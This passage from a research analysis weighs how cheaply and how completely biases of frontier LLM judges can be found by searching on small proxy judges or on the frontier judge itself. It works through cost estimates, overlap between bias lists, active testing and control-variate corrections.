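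Perhaps an item's difficulty mostly determines whether a cue affects it, while training determines which way the cue moves the verdict. If so, a proxy would need to be recent as well as accurate. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a base model on human preferences and another on a frontier judge's verdicts, with the two matched for accuracy. The cue should then change both copies' verdicts on mostly the same items, but in different directions wherever the frontier judge and the human raters also differ in direction.

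## Cost and coverage of testing on small models

Lai and colleagues searched on small judges because API costs and delays made the full search "prohibitively expensive" on closed models, but they give no figures. A team that can afford the full search could run it on the frontier judge itself, and transfer would matter much less. Otherwise, the team needs to know how many of the frontier judge's biases a cheaper search would find.

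### The price of a direct search

The run on Qwen3-8B is the best documented, and its published results imply at least this many verdicts.

| Step | Calculation | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for mistakes on RewardBench | 4 rounds × 2,985 pairs | 11,940 |
| Testing the accepted biases on JudgeBench | 14 biases × 620 pairs | 8,680 |
| Judging the original JudgeBench pairs | 4 rounds × 620 pairs | 2,480 |
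| Total | | 23,100 |

*To Jev or Not to Jev* gives prices for frontier judges, based on the tokens they used and October 2026 list prices. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 per 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts, so 23,100 verdicts would cost about $156. The same number would cost about $7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, $76 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and $308 for Claude Opus 5.5.

These judges returned only a verdict and a probability, while BiasScope also asks for written reasoning. The count also leaves out the longer explanation the judge writes after each mistake and the rejected candidates, whose number Lai and colleagues do not report. The next table gives a rough estimate of the full cost with GPT-5.6, at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

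| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum verdicts | 23,100 at the JudgeBench price | $156 |
| Written reasoning | 300 tokens per verdict | $83 |
| Rejected candidates | One for every accepted bias | $90 |
| Explanations of mistakes | Mistakes on 20% of RewardBench pairs | $19 |
| GPT-5.6 as the teacher | 29,300 rewrites, each reading 1,000 tokens and writing 400 | $199 |
| Total | | $547 |

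The assumed number of rejected candidates may be too low. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o proposed explanations for the preferences of three reward models, and only 35–38% of its proposals passed a test that involved both adding and removing the suspected feature. BiasScope's rule is easier to pass, since a harmless cue passes it almost half the time.

The last item is optional because a team that switches to a closed judge can keep the open-weight teacher that Lai and colleagues used. The teacher has to write new answers for every candidate whichever judge is used, so this work is not an extra cost of testing a closed model. Without the last item, the estimate is about $350 for GPT-5.6 and $650 for Opus 5.5.

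These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. RewardBench answers are shorter than JudgeBench answers, which makes the estimate too high. The service that supplied GPT-5.6 did not state which version it was running, so the estimate uses the price of the Terra version. Prices may also have changed since October.

Delays are not a serious obstacle either. GPT-5.6 with reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds per judgment. At that rate, 23,100 verdicts would take about 17 hours one at a time, or just over an hour with 16 requests running at once. Rao and Callison-Burch ran 16 to 32 requests at once with their language-model judges on most of their material. Written reasoning would make each call slower, but the search would probably still finish within a day.

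Most research teams can therefore afford a single search on a closed judge. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their automated search directly on seven models, including the closed Claude Sonnet 4. They reduced the number of verdicts needed by testing each candidate bias on progressively larger samples and stopping early when the answer was clear.

Lai and colleagues have a stronger case if the statement refers to their whole project. They accepted 197 biases across seven judges. Assuming four rounds for each judge, the main runs took at least 223,000 verdicts, which would cost about $1,500 at GPT-5.6's price. They also ran the search with other teachers, other validation rules and larger datasets. They did this work before October 2026, when prices may have been higher.

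Another disadvantage of a direct search is that a strong judge makes few mistakes to learn from. GPT-6 Astra misjudged only 7.5% of the RewardBench pairs in the test by Li and colleagues. At that rate, 2,985 pairs would give the teacher about 220 mistakes per round, compared with almost 1,400 from LLaMA-3.1-8B. The cues would add some mistakes, but matching LLaMA-3.1-8B's number could take up to 18,700 pairs per round, which would cost about $126 at the same price per verdict. Fewer mistakes may still be enough, because many of LLaMA-3.1-8B's mistakes must have led to the same few diagnoses.

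### The price of confirming proxy findings

A team that searches for biases on a small judge still needs frontier verdicts to check which findings transfer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's list has 48 biases. Testing each on all 620 JudgeBench pairs, plus the original pairs once, takes 30,380 frontier verdicts and costs about $205. That is more than the minimum for searching on the frontier judge directly.

The saving therefore depends on confirming the findings on small samples. Miller's formula for the number of questions also gives the smallest effect that a given number of pairs can reliably detect:

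δ = 2.8 × √(V / n)

Here n is the number of pairs and V is the variance of the change in a verdict. The table uses Wang's approximation for V and assumes an 80% chance of detection. Costs are for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

| Pairs per cue | Detectable rise, judge with 7% errors | Detectable rise, judge with 37% errors | Verdicts for 48 cues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.1 points | 19.1 points | 2,450 | $17 |
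| 100 | 7.1 points | 13.5 points | 4,900 | $33 |
| 200 | 5.1 points | 9.5 points | 9,800 | $66 |
| 620 | 2.9 points | 5.4 points | 30,380 | $205 |

For a strong judge and 100 pairs, the formula slightly understates the smallest detectable effect because so few verdicts change. If the cue causes new errors but no corrections, an exact test needs at least six new errors to reach significance, and the true effect has to be about 8 points for an 80% chance of seeing that many. Correcting for 48 tests raises these thresholds to 11 new errors and about 13 points.

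A sample of 100 pairs is enough to detect the largest known biases. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding an emotional tone to the better answer moved the four closed judges from 2026 by 55 to 77 points, and adding a fake citation to it moved them by 32 to 39. Padding moved them by 11 to 19 points, which is near the smallest effect that 100 pairs can detect. A claimed majority moved them by 1 to 8 points, which a sample of that size would usually miss.

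The team can reuse the rewritten answers from the proxy search, so it can confirm cues in BiasScope's format without a teacher model. But to detect cues that the frontier judge penalizes, the team also has to add each cue to the better answers. With 100 pairs for each version, testing 48 cues takes 9,700 verdicts and costs about $66.

Testing in two stages balances cost and coverage better. In an invented example, 8 of the 48 findings raise the frontier judge's error rate by 8 points, and the other 40 only change a tenth of its verdicts at random. The team tests all 48 on 100 pairs and keeps those that raise the error rate by at least 3 points. About 8 of the real biases and 8 or 9 of the harmless ones pass. Testing these roughly 16 findings on the remaining 520 pairs brings the total to 13,740 verdicts and the cost to $93 instead of $205.

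### How much of another judge's list a search finds

Confirmation gives the transfer rate but not coverage, which requires a second list of biases to compare with the proxy's.

The lists published by Lai and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the biases found in small judges overlap. Their one-round search, which started from social biases, found 12 biases for Qwen2.5-7B, 12 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 21 for Mistral-7B. The lists contain 28 different names. Five appear on all three lists: confirmation bias, length bias, action bias, complexity bias and moral licensing. Seven appear on two lists, and 16 on only one.

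The table shows how many of each judge's biases a search on the other judges would have found.

| Judge of interest | Found by one proxy | Found by the other | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (12 biases) | LLaMA-3.1-8B: 6 (50%) | Mistral-7B: 9 (75%) | 10 (83%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (12 biases) | Qwen2.5-7B: 6 (50%) | Mistral-7B: 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) |
| Mistral-7B (21 biases) | Qwen2.5-7B: 9 (43%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B: 7 (33%) | 11 (52%) |

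Testing on a single proxy found between a third and three-quarters of another judge's biases, even though all three judges are similar in size. Adding a second proxy increased that share in every case. Mistral-7B was the better proxy for both of the other judges, but it has the longest list of biases, and a longer list matches more names by chance.

The names only loosely indicate which biases the judges share. The teacher used "action bias" for two different preferences. For Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, it meant preferring detailed, actionable advice even when it might be dangerous. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it meant preferring an answer that gives the solution outright over one that asks the user to do something. "Completeness", "richness", "content", "elaboration" and "explanation" bias all describe a preference for detail. Counting them as one bias leaves 24 names, six of which appear on all three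 lists.

Some biases match across judges because the judges made mistakes on the same RewardBench prompts. The definitions of "moral licensing" for Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B both mention a script for automated social media interactions. The definitions of "moral disengagement" for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both mention a template for unsolicited political messages. A shared error on one prompt is weak evidence of a general tendency.

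The count also lacks a baseline. Two searches on the same judge might produce different lists, because each search pairs answers with cues at random and the acceptance rule lets through many chance results. If a second search on Qwen2.5-7B produced only 60% of the same names, a 50% overlap with another judge would indicate almost complete agreement. A team can measure this baseline cheaply by running the proxy search twice.

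The main runs allow one comparison between a weak judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a better one from the same developer, Qwen3-8B. Apart from length bias, the search added 13 biases to Qwen3-8B's list. Five of them also appear by name on Qwen2.5-1.5B's list: elaboration bias, action bias, stereotype bias, confirmation bias and moral licensing. That is 38%, or 46% if "actionable bias" counts as a match for "actionable information bias". Lai and colleagues published fewer than 40 of the 48 names on Qwen2.5-1.5B's list, so the full list might contain more matches. But the effects of stereotype bias and moral licensing on Qwen3-8B were indistinguishable from noise, so only three of the five exact matches are convincing.

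### Weak and strong judges on a fixed list

JudgeBiasBench allows a comparison on a fixed list of cues, which avoids the problem with names. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* gives figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5-Turbo is not open-weight, but it is an old and weak judge, so it can stand in for a weak proxy. For some of the cues, the table shows the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

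| Bias | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0% | 11.2% | 22.5% |
| Position | 52.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Bandwagon | 43.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| Beauty (attractive presentation) | 41.1% | 22.1% | 17.6% |
| Authority | 28.2% | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Race | 21.7% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Gender | 16.3% | 10.3% | 8.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo reacted more than Claude to all twelve cues, so a search that found all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's biases would also have found all of Claude's. But a search finds large effects most easily, and the two judges differ in which biases are largest. Only bandwagon bias is among the top four for both. The rank correlation of the twelve bias sizes is −0.04 between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude and 0.26 between GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-R1. It is 0.62 between the two strong judges, Claude and DeepSeek-R1.

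These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only twelve biases, and some of Claude's changes are probably noise. The correlations still agree with the earlier finding that more accurate decision models have biases more like those of the frontier judges. A team that used a weak judge to decide which biases to address first would probably choose the wrong ones for a strong judge.

The clearest evidence on coverage would come from running the same search on a small judge and a frontier judge and comparing the biases found. There may be no such study yet. Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar search method, but they did not study how models judge answers.

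Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, describe a method that would suit this comparison. They collected three language models' verdicts on more than 27,000 pairs of responses and extracted features of the text that predict which response a judge chooses. Sparse autoencoders gave the most interpretable results. Because the method does not start from the judge's mistakes or a list of suspected biases, it can also find features that make a judge less likely to choose a response.

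At GPT-5.6's JudgeBench price, 27,000 verdicts would cost about $183. But the features are only correlated with the verdicts. A judge may appear to favor headings because better answers tend to have them, so each feature still needs a test with an added cue.

### Letting the proxy choose the test pairs

A small judge can also help a team learn more from each frontier verdict. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a small surrogate model to choose which items to test a larger model on. Their method, active testing, favors items the larger model is likely to do badly on, since these affect its average score the most.

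Choosing such items would normally make the larger model look worse than it is. The method corrects for this by giving each result a weight. When the team tests only a small part of the pool, the weight is approximately

weight = 1 / (N × q)

where N is the number of items in the pool and q the probability of choosing this one. An item that is three times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts for a third as much, and the average stays unbiased.

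Berrada and colleagues tested this on text classification, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive. They used surrogates with 7 and 70 billion parameters to choose items for Llama 2 models of both sizes. Across all settings, the squared error of the estimated loss was a median of 32% lower than with random items. Since squared error is inversely proportional to sample size, 100 chosen items gave about the same accuracy as 147 random ones. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked well for the model ten times its size.

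In Berrada and colleagues' main experiments, the correct labels were the expensive part. A bias test on JudgeBench already has labels, so the main cost is paying for verdicts from the frontier model. The team also tested this case, choosing the items on which the 7-billion-parameter surrogate did worst. Their method beat random selection on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

The choice of surrogate depends on whether the labels are known. If they are missing, the surrogate has to predict the right answer, and one that shares the larger model's errors can't reveal them. This may be why the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which belongs to a different model family, was an efficient surrogate for Llama models on a harder test of general knowledge. Similar errors are an advantage when the labels are known, because the surrogate then has to predict the larger model's behavior.

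Active testing can fail when labels are wrong. On one dataset, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did worse than random selection. Of the 45 items on which the evaluated model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled, and removing suspect items solved the problem. JudgeBench has a similar risk because about 6.6% of its pairs contain two answers with the same result. A proxy is often marked wrong on such pairs, so the method would use frontier verdicts on them. Removing these pairs first would avoid this.

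Berrada and colleagues did not test judges or cues. In a bias test, the proxy would have to predict which pairs the cue will affect, and a proxy that predicts ordinary errors may not do this well enough.

### Combining cheap and expensive verdicts

A team can instead choose pairs at random and use the proxy's verdicts to correct for an unlucky sample. Statisticians call this a control variate. The team runs the frontier judge on n pairs and the proxy on all N, and calculates

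estimate = Y_n − β(X_n − X_N)

Y_n is the cue's average effect on the frontier judge in the sample. X_n is its average effect on the proxy for the same pairs, X_N is its average effect on the proxy for all pairs, and β is the slope that best predicts the frontier judge's result from the proxy's. If X_n is larger than X_N, the sample probably contains pairs that are unusually sensitive to the cue, so the formula lowers the estimate.

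The correction never assumes that the two judges have the same average bias. Its benefit depends only on r, the correlation between their reactions on individual pairs. With the best β and a very large N, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − r²

and with a limited number of pairs by 1 − r²(1 − n/N). The table shows the effect for 100 frontier pairs when N is large.

| Correlation r | Remaining variance | Equivalent number of random pairs |
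|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 97% | 103 |
| 0.30 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 202 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 526 |

Measurements by Lukassen and colleagues suggest that r is usually low. If two judges change the same share of verdicts, r is how often one changes its verdict when the other does, minus how often it does so when the other does not. For decision models and text judges, these figures were 27% and 10% overall, so r would be about 0.17 and the saving 3%. For padding on the better answer, r would be 0.25 and the saving 6%. For emotional tone, r would be 0.63 and the saving 40%, but the design of the tone test inflates both.

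Averaging over several proxies or repeated verdicts would remove some of the noise and raise r. Lukassen and colleagues estimated that a prompt's underlying sensitivity correlates at 0.95 between the two kinds of judge, so r has room to rise. But the frontier judge's own randomness limits how well any proxy can predict a single verdict.

A related limit applies when a judge replaces human labels. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, cite earlier work showing that if a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correcting for its bias can at best halve the number of true labels needed. Halving the sample corresponds to an r of 0.71 in the table. The limit does not apply directly to a proxy judge, but it also shows how quickly the savings shrink when the substitute measurement is imperfect.

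### Comparing the designs

The table compares six ways to look for biases in a frontier judge. Costs cover only verdicts from GPT-5.6 with reasoning, priced as bare verdicts. Confirmation means testing 100 pairs with the cue on the better answer and 100 with it on the worse one.

| Design | Frontier verdicts | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very small proxy | none | $0 | No evidence about the frontier judge |
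| Small proxies from several families | none | $0 | May all lack the same frontier biases |
| One accurate, mid-sized proxy | none | $0 | Misses preferences specific to the frontier judge's family |
| Proxy search, 48 findings confirmed | 9,700 | $66 | Unknown coverage |
| One round of direct search | 9,185 | $62 | Few mistakes to learn from |
| Full direct search | at least 23,100 | at least $156 | Highest cost |

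The first three designs only produce hypotheses. The overlap between the small judges' lists suggests that using several families would improve coverage, and a bias that appears in all of them is a good candidate to test first. A mid-sized proxy should produce a shorter and more relevant list. If that list has 19 biases, as Qwen2.5-14B's did, confirming them takes only 3,900 verdicts and costs about $26.

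A mid-sized proxy need not be expensive. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.02 per million input tokens for Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter Decider, and nothing for output. At about 1,500 tokens per pair, 23,100 verdicts would cost less than a dollar. But decision models like Decider return no explanations, so BiasScope's teacher model would have little to analyze. The team would need a method that proposes biases from the answers alone, such as those of Arcuschin and Wedgwood and their colleagues.

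One round of direct search costs about as much as confirming the 48 proxy findings. The estimate assumes the same yield as for Qwen3-8B, whose first round found 9 of its 14 biases using 40% of the verdicts. A frontier judge would probably yield fewer. The round also provides a second list of biases for measuring the proxy's coverage. If it finds nine real biases and the proxy search had already found five of them, the estimated coverage is 56%. With so few biases, the 95% interval runs from 21% to 86%, which is too wide to confirm that a proxy is good, though the check can still reveal a very poor one.

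For a team testing a single frontier judge on ordinary answers, the best value seems to be confirming a mid-sized proxy's findings on small samples and adding one round of direct search. Together, these cost roughly $90 in bare verdicts. A team that can spend a few hundred dollars has little reason not to run the full direct search, preferably with cues on both answers, which BiasScope's procedure lacks.

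A proxy would save much more money when the inputs are long. At 50,000 tokens per pair, GPT-5.6 costs $0.10 per verdict for the input alone, so 23,100 verdicts cost over $2,300. But small judges are also less reliable on long texts. On a long-context test in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the small decision model Kev-4B was right on 78% of pairs of about 4,000 tokens but only 59% of pairs of about 8,000, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning stayed above 80% on both. Even the best decision models were 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6 across all lengths.

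No test design guarantees a complete list of biases, but Feuer and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not need one. Their method measures how much a chosen kind of change, such as new formatting, shifts a judge's scores. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise so that the remaining effect rarely exceeds a set limit. With four judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings. The guarantee covers only the changes a team has measured and unknown biases whose effects are no larger, so a team that has never tested an angry tone would not know whether its effect falls within the limit.
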